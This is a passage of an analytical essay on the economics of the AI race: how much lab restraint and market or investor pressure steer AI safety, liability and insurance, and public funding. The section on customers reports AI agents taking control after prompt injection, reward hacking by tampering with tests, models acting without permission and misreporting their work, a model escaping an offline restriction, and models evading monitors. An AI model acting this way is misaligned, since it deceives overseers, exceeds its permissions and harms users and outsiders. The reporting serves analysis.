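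Critics had other explanations. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, the call was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that would protect them from competitors. He had made a similar charge against Anthropic a year earlier. At that time Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Anthropic's leaders were sincere. Berkowitz suggests that, with elections 51 days away and Congress suddenly keen to act, volunteering for restraint may have been the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

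Then, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if safety had not improved enough. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei called six weeks substantial, because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

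Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which studies how fast AI may advance, estimate a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a median estimate that dangerous capabilities will arrive 2 to 3 days later, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The six-week wait causes a delay of only a few days because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, and the training run can presumably use whatever the researchers learn while they wait.

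The 14-day wait is shorter but could matter more, because it would apply to every new model. Lifland estimates that, if Anthropic kept it up, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. The 126 days in the title is the delay from the 60-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm either one, and nobody has yet been able to test such a model against the events it describes.

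Despite the delay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that an index provider was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the essay. The post also complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. That complaint is fair, but the post also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors. So the delay was probably real, and Anthropic's own lawyers thought it might be costly.

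In the race model, when all competitors know where the others stand, the leader takes precautions only up to the size of its lead. Amodei describes almost the same limit, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest rival, its delay used up nearly half of that lead in calendar time, but only a few days by the forecasters' estimate. A lab that cared only about winning would not have given up even those days, but one that also feared a disaster would have done roughly what Anthropic did. We cannot infer from the delay how much Anthropic cared about winning and how much about avoiding a disaster.

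A lab that kept waiting after a rival had overtaken it would be a clearer sign of restraint. Amodei says Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June. This is the best evidence of restraint so far, but Anthropic was ahead in this case too, and the estimate is Amodei's own.

### How much does a lead allow?

If the time for precautions has to come from America's lead over China, the length of that lead matters a great deal. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. The true gap may be about two months longer, because American labs tend to hold back their best models before release.

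Seven months is little time for safety work, but a slowdown may use it up less quickly than Amodei fears, because Chinese labs rely partly on American labs' work. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top US labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which ought to put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese labs make up about half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. They also save money by waiting for American labs to test methods and data first.

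Slowing US labs could also slow the Chinese labs that learn from them. If US labs held every new model back for another six months before release, Chinese labs would also wait six months longer to copy it, and the gap might hardly change. If the US instead limited the compute or methods its labs could use, it would lose part of its lead, though ChinaTalk argues that it would probably keep some of it. Lifland, however, thinks that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slowdown, longer than a lead of this size allows, so he wants the US to pause and seek an agreement with China.

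Short leads also ease the fear of concentrated power, since a lab that is seven months ahead may not stay ahead long enough to dominate anybody. But they make the race dangerous. In the model, a team can be careful only if it has a long lead. Hadshar notes the same conflict. A single AI developer would have no competitor pushing it to skimp on safety, but nobody could check it either, and the scramble to become that developer might be the most dangerous part.

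The two goals conflict less if enmity can change. When all the teams know each other's capabilities and *m* is 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 67 per cent chance of disaster both for two teams with an enmity of 1 and for five teams with an enmity of 0.5. Five labs could therefore share power instead of two, with no extra danger, if each minded the others' success half as much. Inspectors whom all sides trust might reduce enmity somewhat by reducing fear, but they would do much less about a lab or a government that simply wants to win.

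## Can markets steer AI towards good outcomes?

A lab that wants to win the AI race still needs people to buy its models, which gives customers some influence over what it builds. At best, labs compete to offer AI that is useful, cheap and safe, and most of the benefit goes to the people who use it. The history of earlier technologies supports at least the expectation that users will get most of the benefit.

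### The small share that innovators keep

*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimates that American innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers, mostly through lower prices.

A firm that finds a cheaper way to make something can cut its price or keep the savings as profit. Nordhaus therefore compared productivity growth with profit margins in American businesses outside farming. Margins were only slightly higher when productivity grew fast, which suggests that innovators kept about 7 per cent of the gain in the first year. He assumed that this share then shrinks by 20 per cent a year, as patents expire and rivals copy the idea or improve on it. Innovators would then keep about 2.6 per cent of the gain after five years and 0.9 per cent after ten.

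The gain to society lasts much longer. Nordhaus uses a growth rate of 3 per cent a year for the economy and discounts future profits at 10 per cent a year. The innovator's share of the whole gain is then roughly

*first-year share* × (10% − 3%) / (10% − 3% + 20%)

If innovators capture 7 per cent of an innovation's value to society in its first year, they capture 1.8 per cent of its total value. Nordhaus's eight main estimates of the first-year share average 8.3 per cent, which gives his published figure of 2.2 per cent of total value. His other estimates range from 1.3 to 3.3 per cent.

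The 2.2 per cent counts only profits above the normal return on investment, so innovators also got their costs back. It is an average over all productivity growth, including improvements nobody owned, such as better weather forecasts, so the owner of a patented product probably kept more. The productivity figures also leave out most harms to others, such as smoke from a power station.

Nordhaus's estimate implies that firms invest too little, though he doesn't discuss the question. Suppose an invention costs 10, including a normal return for its investors, and creates 100 of value beyond that cost. At Nordhaus's rate, the inventor takes in 12.2 and everyone else gains 97.8. If the same invention cost 13, the inventor would lose 0.8 by making it and so would refuse, and society would miss a gain of 97. Users gain a lot from the inventions that firms make, but firms have little reason to attempt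 the more expensive ones.

The share of value that producers capture also varies by industry. Nordhaus notes that drug companies seem to capture a substantial part of the value of new products, while farmers and farm equipment makers capture little. These differences can distort the mix of technologies that get built, even where users do well overall.

### Do AI labs keep so little?

So far, AI's users seem to be getting a similar bargain. In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI was worth about $97 billion a year to American adults beyond what they paid for it. They based this on how much money people said they would want to give it up for a month. Such answers are rough and leave out any harm to other people. OpenAI was losing money at the time and still is, so it has not yet kept any of this value as profit.

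Investors expect that to change. OpenAI's latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. If that valuation consisted entirely of profit above the normal return, and OpenAI kept 2.2 per cent of the value it created, it would have to create about $57 trillion. This is nearly half of the world's annual output, though OpenAI would have all its future years to create it. A technology as general as AI might create that much. If it doesn't, either OpenAI will keep an unusually large share of the value it creates or its investors have paid too much.

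Something similar happened in the late 1990s, when the value of American computer and internet companies rose by about $6 trillion. Nordhaus calculated that the rise would be justified if the companies kept most of the value they created. If they kept 7 per cent, the boom in productivity justified a rise of only about $400 billion. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) reports his suggestion that investors' mistake about this share partly caused the bubble.

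Labs have some advantages over the internet companies of 2000, which almost anyone could imitate. Few firms can afford to train a frontier model, and an employer might pay a lab nearly as much for an agent as it used to pay the worker the agent replaced. How much of that money the labs keep will depend largely on how quickly competitors can offer the same thing for less.

### Cheaper models that anyone can run

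Prices for AI models of a given ability have fallen very quickly. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* compared the cheapest models that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge. The price of processing a million tokens, or pieces of words, with these models fell from $20 in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Customers who want the newest model save much less, because its maker can charge more until rivals catch up.

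AI labs can catch up with the leaders quickly. Chinese labs make the best open-weight models, and Epoch AI estimates that they trail American labs by only about seven months. Anyone with enough chips can download an open-weight model and run it, so the price of using it tends towards the cost of the computing.

Suppose a lab keeps 30 per cent of a new model's value at first, but competition halves that share every seven months. Under Nordhaus's method, with the same growth and discount rates, the lab would end up with about 1.7 per cent of the total value, a smaller share than his average innovator keeps.

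But the models that spread most easily may also be easier to misuse. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI safety, launched a public tracker of its results in early December 2026. One test hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, and measures how often at least one of 15 attempts takes control of the agent. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a rate of 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Open-weight models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones.

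A company that sells access to its model has an economic reason to protect it, because it loses business if attackers take the model over. It can also add new defences at any time. The developer of an open-weight model may earn nothing from the people who run it and cannot recall the copies. The competition that leaves so much value with users therefore also weakens the developer's reason to pay for safeguards.

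### Do customers pay for good behaviour?

Customers have a selfish reason to want honest models. An agent asked to make a program pass its tests may tamper with the tests instead of fixing the program, which researchers call reward hacking. The customer then pays for a program that doesn't work.

Gray Swan measured how often agents cheat like this across 25 scenarios. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a separate test from the non-profit Center for AI Safety.

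| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | – |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| xAI's Grok | 50.9% | 78% |
| Google's Gemini | 62.8% | 75% |

*Gray Swan's figures are for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The CheatBench figures may be for other versions.*

Even the low rates matter, because agents get many chances to cheat each day. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's advice to aim for a rate "very close to 0%". With 50 chances a day, GPT-6.2 would cheat about every two and a half days, Opus 5.5 twice a day and Gemini 3.8 Flash 31 times a day. Agents may cheat less in real work than in tests designed to catch them cheating.

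In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, over safety concerns. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe, and that it did not always report accurately what it had done. It was also less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Customers want persistence, but a persistent agent may also ignore limits. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying there is "a trade-off" for anything to do with safety.

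OpenAI's sales since then give little sign that customers reward good behaviour. GPT-6, released in September, sold very well, even though the UK's AI Security Institute had found it more likely than earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. GPT-6.2 had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test, but its debut was weak. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. That was about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below the company's forecast, and people familiar with the matter largely blamed the new model.

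This comparison can't settle the question, though. The two models differed in much more than honesty, and customers may have found GPT-6.2 a smaller improvement. Gray Swan didn't publish its rates until December, so they could not have influenced sales in November. A better test would be whether business customers move towards the models with low rates over the next few months, after allowing for price and ability.

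Buyers seem to give AI agents less freedom when they distrust agents in general. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reports that in July, 75 per cent of surveyed organisations using autonomous agents let them make some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year. In August, the share was 56 per cent. A fall this large in one month may partly reflect a change in who answered, but it followed a widely reported incident in July in which AI agents exploited flaws in a test environment. *Making AI trustworthy does not constrain growth*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, similarly argues that large companies won't hand over their data and decisions to models they don't trust.

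These buyers are restricting what agents may do, but none of the 180 technology executives PYMNTS surveyed between May and July planned to cut their AI budget. Labs can therefore still sell agents that need constant supervision, though probably for less than agents that could also replace the supervisor. This price difference gives labs a strong commercial reason to make agents reliable for the customer.

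### What buyers can't see, and what they don't mind

Customers can pay extra for good behaviour only if they can recognise it. Suppose a well-behaved model is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 85 to provide, while a badly behaved one is worth 60 and costs 50. A buyer who can't tell them apart and thinks each equally likely will pay up to 80. The maker of the good model would lose at least 5 on each sale and would stop selling it, leaving only the bad model. With a reliable public test, the buyer would pay up to 100 for the good model, and its maker could stay in business.

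Gray Swan's tracker could be such a test, and the company's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, hopes it will start a "race to the top". But buyers will find the existing tests hard to compare. OpenAI's models took the first four places in Gray Swan's test, while Opus 5.5 did best in CheatBench, followed by Muse Spark 1.3, which cheated 39 per cent of the time. Models may also learn to behave well only when someone is checking. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that models can detect when they are being monitored and that evading the monitors can be the most efficient way to earn reward in training. If developers start training models to score well on public tests, the scores will become less useful to buyers.

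Better information would not help people who aren't customers. Rai reports that an experimental OpenAI model gained access to an Australian health system's database. The patients in that database had not bought anything from OpenAI, so they could not take their business elsewhere. A customer might even prefer an agent that bends the rules in ways that harm others, such as one that copies a competitor's data to finish a job faster.

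Customers also can't reject a model that isn't for sale. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline got round the restriction during training and used a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the training run. It then halted training of its most powerful models until it had added precautions, even though no customer had been in a position to complain.

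### Lawsuits and insurance

Liability law can make a lab pay for harm to outsiders. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries, and in 2025 the company agreed to pay them $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. That equals about two weeks of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in late 2026, but it is enough to make a lab consider licensing books instead. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy who killed himself allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, which OpenAI disputes. This kind of claim is harder to win because the family has to show that the chatbot's answers helped cause the death.

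Contracts often leave business customers with the risk. Sweeney (2026), in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, argues that vendors sell a licence and then leave the buyer to handle training, redesign the work and manage the risk. She wants vendors to share responsibility for the results they promise. A buyer can insist on this if it has several suppliers to choose from, but will find it harder once it has rebuilt its business around a single model.

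Insurance could turn an uncertain harm into a regular premium. If insurers charged companies less for using well-behaved agents, those companies would have a reason to care about cheating rates, even if the victims were strangers. But some insurers are avoiding the risk. Since January 2026, they have been able to use standard wording from the American firm Verisk that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. Refusing cover may be sensible for insurers until they have enough claims to estimate the risk, but it leaves the labs without a price that could guide them.

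The largest harms AI could cause would exceed any lab's ability to pay. If a new OpenAI model had a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster that cost the world $10 trillion, the expected harm would be $10 billion. But OpenAI's owners can lose at most the company itself, so their expected loss would be only $1.25 billion at the latest valuation. A $5 billion precaution that removed the danger would therefore be worth it for society but not for the shareholders, even if courts always found the guilty party and made it pay everything it had.

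Nuclear power faced this problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would cover an American power station for only $60 million. Companies were unwilling to build reactors without a limit on their liability, so under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 the government promised another $500 million and capped the industry's liability at the total. Strict liability for disasters may therefore stop a useful technology, while a cap leaves the public to bear the worst losses.

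### Investors who stop paying

Investors can influence a lab before it has sold a product or caused any harm, by refusing to fund it. In the autumn of 2026 many began to have doubts. On 29 October Meta's shares fell nearly 7 per cent after it raised its forecast of capital spending and reported a disappointing profit, according to The News International's *US tech stocks tumble as AI spending jitters spark market sell-off*. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology companies, was on course to lose more than $2 trillion in the sell-off.

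The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that, as well as worrying about returns, investors feared the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would stall the construction of data centres, which many local communities oppose. Analysts at the bank UBS thought that pauses could put at risk about 30 per cent of the American capacity expected in 2028.

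Bank of America surveyed fund managers between 6 and 12 November. CNA's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* reports that 52 per cent expected a large cloud company to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, up from 30 per cent in October, according to Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה*. Only 16 per cent wanted companies to increase capital spending, and a record net 38 per cent thought companies were investing too much. The 169 managers who answered these questions manage $461 billion.

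Some AI builders were already paying more to borrow. By 25 November the yield on bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing capacity, had reached almost 18 per cent, according to Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. The cost of insuring lenders against a default by CoreWeave, Oracle or Alphabet hit a record. Unlike these companies' debt, much of the harm their computers might help to cause has no market price.

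Still, similar doubts have not stopped the spending before. Asianet Newsable's *BofA Survey Finds Most Fund Managers Now Worried About Overinvestment* reports that most managers in the bank's November 2025 survey already thought companies were overinvesting. Spending by the five largest builders then more than doubled in a year. Even after the latest sell-off, more fund managers held an unusually large share of technology stocks than held an unusually small one. Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades* adds that strategists at Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs remained optimistic. Anthropic raised $81 billion that month in the largest public share offering ever.

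Investors also care mainly about sales. When the report of OpenAI's flat revenue came out in December, the companies most dependent on OpenAI saw their shares fall most. Oracle's fell 9.4 per cent in a day and Microsoft's 3.7 per cent, while those of Meta, which rents no computing capacity to OpenAI, fell only 0.3 per cent, according to *Hyperscaler-Aktien nach dem OpenAI-Schock*. If customers won't pay for a better-behaved model, investors will see the money spent on its behaviour as wasted. They will support safety when it brings in customers or protects the company from lawsuits and new laws, so they mostly amplify pressure from customers, courts and lawmakers.

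### Markets that fail and governments that fail

Some critics think it is a mistake to rely on markets to steer AI. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) object to "blind faith in markets to guide technological development" in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They argue that an economy devoted to endless growth will produce AI that pursues growth at people's expense. They want society to treat AI as a commons, cap the resources it uses and favour tools that support people over agents that act for themselves.

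They are right that competition and the rush to make a profit can work against safety, as the race model also suggests. Their larger claim is weaker, because they do not show how an economy's goals would get into an AI system's training. A company trains its model to please customers, who usually want a working program or a correct answer and have no particular interest in economic growth. A government in a military race would have reason to hurry even if its economy had stopped growing. And a cap on resources would restrict a medical model as much as a harmful one, unless someone decided how to divide the resources between them.

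Defenders of markets reply that governments fail too, because officials can be ill-informed, open to lobbying or keen on control themselves. They argue that a market should be compared with the public institution that would replace it, which would also fall short of the ideal.

The strength of this reply depends on how much the government has to know. Officials choosing which designs to fund would have to predict which will work, and they have often been bad at that. They would need to know much less to make labs publish independent test results or carry insurance, and companies would still decide what to build. Even these modest rules could go wrong if large labs helped write them so that small labs couldn't afford to comply. But the markets that their defenders want to protect already depend on patents, contracts and liability, which governments had to create.

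## Can public money build what investors will not?

Governments and charities can pay for a technology that investors turn down. They can use push funding, such as grants, which pays for research in advance, or pull funding, such as prizes, which promises payment for a result. In the rule for what a funder builds, push funding lowers the part of *K* that the developer has to cover, and pull funding raises what the developer earns if the project succeeds.

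Project A, described at the start, is worth 100 to society, earns its developer 5 and costs 8. If it had only an even chance of success, the developer's expected return would be 2.5, which is 5.5 less than the cost. A grant of slightly more than 5.5 would cover the shortfall. So would a promise to pay slightly more than 11 on success, because the developer expects to collect it half the time. On average the public pays about the same either way.

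The choice between a grant and a promised payment matters more when developers know things that the funder doesn't. A developer who privately gives the project a 10 per cent chance will still accept a grant that covers the whole cost. The same developer would ignore a promise of 12, since a 10 per cent chance of earning 17 is worth only 1.7, far less than the cost of 8. Only developers who put the chance above 47 per cent would go ahead, and the public would pay nothing if their projects failed. But a promise does little for a developer who can't raise the 8 upfront. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) therefore treats pull funding as a supplement to grants.

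The promise also has to bind the buyer. Once a company has spent *K*, a government that buys its vaccine can push the price down towards the cost of making each dose, and a company that expects this won't spend *K*. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, model such a promise as a solution and find that the best terms depend on how close the product is to being ready.

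### A promise to buy vaccines

In 2007 Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia, Britain and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The World Health Organization estimated that it was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. A vaccine had existed since 2000, but it was expensive and designed for the strains common in rich countries.

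Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, launched the scheme in 2009. Companies competed for ten-year contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, or 15 per cent of the projected need, secured $225 million, the same 15 per cent share of the fund. GSK and Pfizer each signed such a contract in 2010. The fund topped up the price to $7 for roughly the first fifth of the doses, which added an average of 75 cents a dose over the whole contract.

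The designers linked the subsidy to capacity because a plain subsidy per dose would have let a single supplier build a small factory and still collect the entire fund, only more slowly.

Deliveries of pneumococcal vaccine grew from 7 million doses in 2010 to 161 million in 2019, according to Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report*, and totaled just over a billion in ten years. By the end of 2019, 60 of the 73 eligible countries had introduced the vaccine. Gavi expected the scheme to prevent more than 700,000 child deaths by 2020.

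The $1.5 billion commitment covered only part of the cost. Of the $448 million that Gavi spent on the vaccine in 2019, $74 million came from the commitment and the rest from Gavi's general budget. Pneumococcal vaccine accounted for about 43 per cent of Gavi's vaccine spending between 2016 and 2020, according to *Development strategy and lessons learned for a 10-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccine (PNEUMOSIL®)*.

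### How much did the promise cause?

The Advance Market Commitment probably did little for research. *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, criticises the donors for choosing a disease for which a vaccine was already on sale. GSK's and Pfizer's new versions were in late trials before the scheme began, and the two companies received 82 per cent of the fund. A later evaluation for Gavi found no evidence that the scheme had sped up the vaccines then in development. The Serum Institute of India brought out a third vaccine in December 2019, but it had also received substantial push funding.

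The effect on supply looks much larger. Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with one against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi bought both over a similar period but made an advance commitment only for the pneumococcal vaccine. Coverage with that vaccine in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster. If its coverage had grown as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine's, 67 million fewer children would have received it, and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

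Economists who had helped to design the scheme made this comparison, and it covers only one other vaccine. *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside reviews, calls robustness checks on the estimates an obvious next step. Countries may also have wanted the pneumococcal vaccine more than the other one. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* lists other things that helped, including a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization, and says nobody can attribute the results to the commitment alone.

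But the scheme would still look worthwhile even if the comparison were badly wrong. If the comparison exaggerates the effect tenfold, the $1.24 billion promised to GSK and Pfizer, plus the price of the extra vaccine, bought 1.2 million healthy years at about $1,100 each. The World Health Organization counted a treatment as highly cost-effective if each healthy year cost less than one year's income per person, which was $1,638 in Gavi's countries in 2009. The scheme would miss that threshold only if the comparison exaggerated its effect more than about fifteenfold.

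MSF argues that the donors negotiated without knowing the companies' costs, and that a lower price might have been enough. Pfizer later accepted $2.90, and the Serum Institute reportedly planned to charge $2. Kremer and colleagues reply that offering too little was the more dangerous mistake, because the companies might have refused and children would have gone without. This defence depends heavily on what else the donors could have done with the money. If their next-best option saved a healthy year of life for $1,638, offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 as long as the lower offer carried more than a 1.5 per cent risk of refusal. If they could have saved a healthy year elsewhere for $150, the risk would have had to exceed 25 per cent.

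Even the generous price didn't prevent shortages. MSF reports that supply fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014 because the companies built only enough capacity to fill their contracts, which were based on forecasts that were too low.

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, is a better test of whether pull funding can hasten research. The government ordered $29.2 billion worth of vaccines in advance, including 100 million doses from Pfizer for $2 billion if its vaccine worked. Regulators authorised the first vaccine within seven months of the programme's launch. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, think the orders probably sped up research, but note that demand was enormous anyway and that the vaccines drew on decades of publicly funded science.

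It may not be a coincidence that the pneumococcal scheme was for a nearly finished vaccine. Kremer and colleagues point out that companies with a product close to market have the most reason to lobby for such a scheme, and politicians want results while they are still in office. Pull funding can therefore end up going to technologies that already have investors and need it least.

### Solar power

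Solar power had public support for much longer. Bell Labs, the research arm of America's telephone monopoly, made the first practical silicon cell in 1954, and the space programme was an early customer. After the oil crisis of 1973, the US government paid for research and bought panels in batches. In 1994 Japan began to pay half the cost of rooftop systems. In 2000 a German law guaranteed the owners of new panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, more than three times what households paid for electricity. Electricity users paid for this through their bills, and by the mid-2010s payments to solar owners came to about €10 billion a year.

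According to Our World in Data, solar panels cost about $106 per watt of capacity in 1976 and 38 cents in 2019, after inflation. The price fell by about a fifth each time the world's total solar capacity doubled. Cheaper panels also sell better, so this pattern doesn't show that subsidies made panels cheap.

In *Beyond the Learning Curve* (2006), Gregory Nemet tried to separate the causes of the fall in solar panel costs. Between 1980 and 2001, larger factories accounted for 43 per cent of the fall, more efficient panels for 30 per cent and cheaper silicon for 12 per cent. Practice at making panels explained little of this. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik covered the years up to 2012 in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (2018), and credited policies that enlarged the market with about 60 per cent of the decline. They attribute private research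 and bigger factories to a growing market, and the growing market to policy. This seems fair, since few people connected to a power grid would have bought panels without a subsidy, but the study assumes the link rather than testing it.

Todd Gerarden's *Demanding Innovation* (2023) comes closer to a test by modelling how solar panel makers decide what to invest in, then removing the subsidies from the model. Leaving aside any effect on technology, subsidies raised the adoption of solar panels by 49 per cent between 2010 and 2015. The innovation they encouraged increased the environmental benefits by at least 22 per cent. Much of that increase went to countries that hadn't paid the subsidy, because manufacturers sell the same improved panels everywhere. A country that subsidises a technology, like an inventor, therefore captures only a small share of the value, though Germany still chose to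 subsidise solar panels.

### Concorde

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, an airliner that would fly at twice the speed of sound. Development cost them more than £1 billion, several times the first estimate. The engineers were right that the aircraft could work, but it was noisy, burned a great deal of fuel and carried only about 100 passengers. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy it in 1973, and only 14 entered service, all with the two countries' state airlines.

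Britain's new government wanted to cancel Concorde in 1964 but found that the treaty with France had no exit clause. Britain also needed French goodwill because it hoped to join the European Common Market. Neither reason for continuing depended on whether airlines wanted the plane.

The German solar law also cost a lot of money, and some of it was wasted because panel prices fell faster than officials cut the payments. But the law paid for electricity from any manufacturer's panels, so a bad manufacturer lost its customers without any official having to admit a mistake. With Concorde, the governments had chosen the product, the makers and eventually the buyers.

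### The state as innovator

The economist Mariana Mazzucato argues in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) that public agencies take the early risks that investors avoid. Her best-known example is the iPhone. American defence money paid for the early internet, satellite positioning and the research behind the voice assistant Siri, and public grants supported early work on touchscreens. Apple combined these technologies skilfully, but only after the state had funded the riskiest work. She also complains that the public bears the losses while private owners keep the gains. The US government lent $465 million to Tesla and guaranteed a $535 million loan to the solar company Solyndra. Tesla repaid its loan early, and the government earned interest but no share of the company's later growth. Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011, and taxpayers lost nearly all the money.

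Alberto Mingardi replies in *A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State* (2015) that Mazzucato picks her cases from the successes. If we trace the parts of a successful product back to their origins, we will often find public money, because governments have funded so much research, but we won't find the grants that led nowhere. Mingardi also doubts that officials deserve credit for uses they never imagined, such as online shopping, which nobody at the Pentagon was planning when it set out to connect computers.

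Companies that win grants may do better simply because officials pick the stronger applicants. To address this, Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) studied companies that applied to the US Department of Energy for small research grants. Officials had ranked the applicants, so she could compare those just above the cut-off with those just below it. A first grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital and led to more patents and revenue. Companies short of money gained the most, apparently because the grant let them build a prototype. Later grants of about $1 million did much less.

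This supports part of Mazzucato's case, since public money got companies past a stage that investors wouldn't fund. It also fits her critics' view, because the grants that worked were small and spread over many companies, and private investors decided what happened next. We can't learn from Howell's grants or the iPhone whether a government can choose well when it has to put billions into one design.

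### Steering AI towards workers

Public money could also favour AI that raises wages. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, work out which innovations help workers and when steering innovation is worth its cost. In their model, an innovation does more good if it complements labour, if the workers it helps are relatively poor, and if labour accounts for a large share of the cost of the goods it affects. In a 2021 draft, they contrast satellite navigation, which opened driving jobs to more people, with self-driving cars, which may mainly replace drivers.

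Their argument starts from an ideal government that can move income between people without loss. It would choose whichever technology produces the most and then share out the proceeds. Real governments lose something when they tax and redistribute, so they have a reason to influence wages through technology instead.

Suppose technology X produces $110, of which workers earn $50 and owners $60, while technology Y produces $105, of which workers earn $65 and owners $40. Under X, the government could bring workers up to $65 by giving them $15. If each dollar it moves costs another 50 cents in administration and lost output, owners would pay $22.50 and keep $37.50, which is less than they would earn under Y. If each dollar moved costs only another 20 cents, owners would pay $18 and keep $42, so X plus redistribution is better for them and no worse for workers. The break-even point is about 33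 cents. Steering which technologies get built therefore matters more where the safety net is weak or wasteful.

Now suppose AI has pushed wages under X down from 50 to 10. Y still raises wages by 30 per cent and still reduces output by 5, so workers gain only 3 and owners lose 8. Giving workers the 3 directly would cost owners 4.5, even at the higher rate of waste. Steering works through wages, so it becomes less effective when wages are a small part of what people live on.

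Korinek and Stiglitz find that the benefits of steering technology at first increase as it devalues labour, presumably because poorer workers need each extra dollar more. Past a critical point, the benefits decline and the best policy shifts towards redistribution. Any remaining steering should then aim more at people's well-being than at their productivity. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek suggests a basic income that starts small and grows with the income that doesn't come from work. Labour still earns about half of the world's income, so steering still has plenty of scope, but agents that do whole jobs could change that before a research programme delivers its first results.

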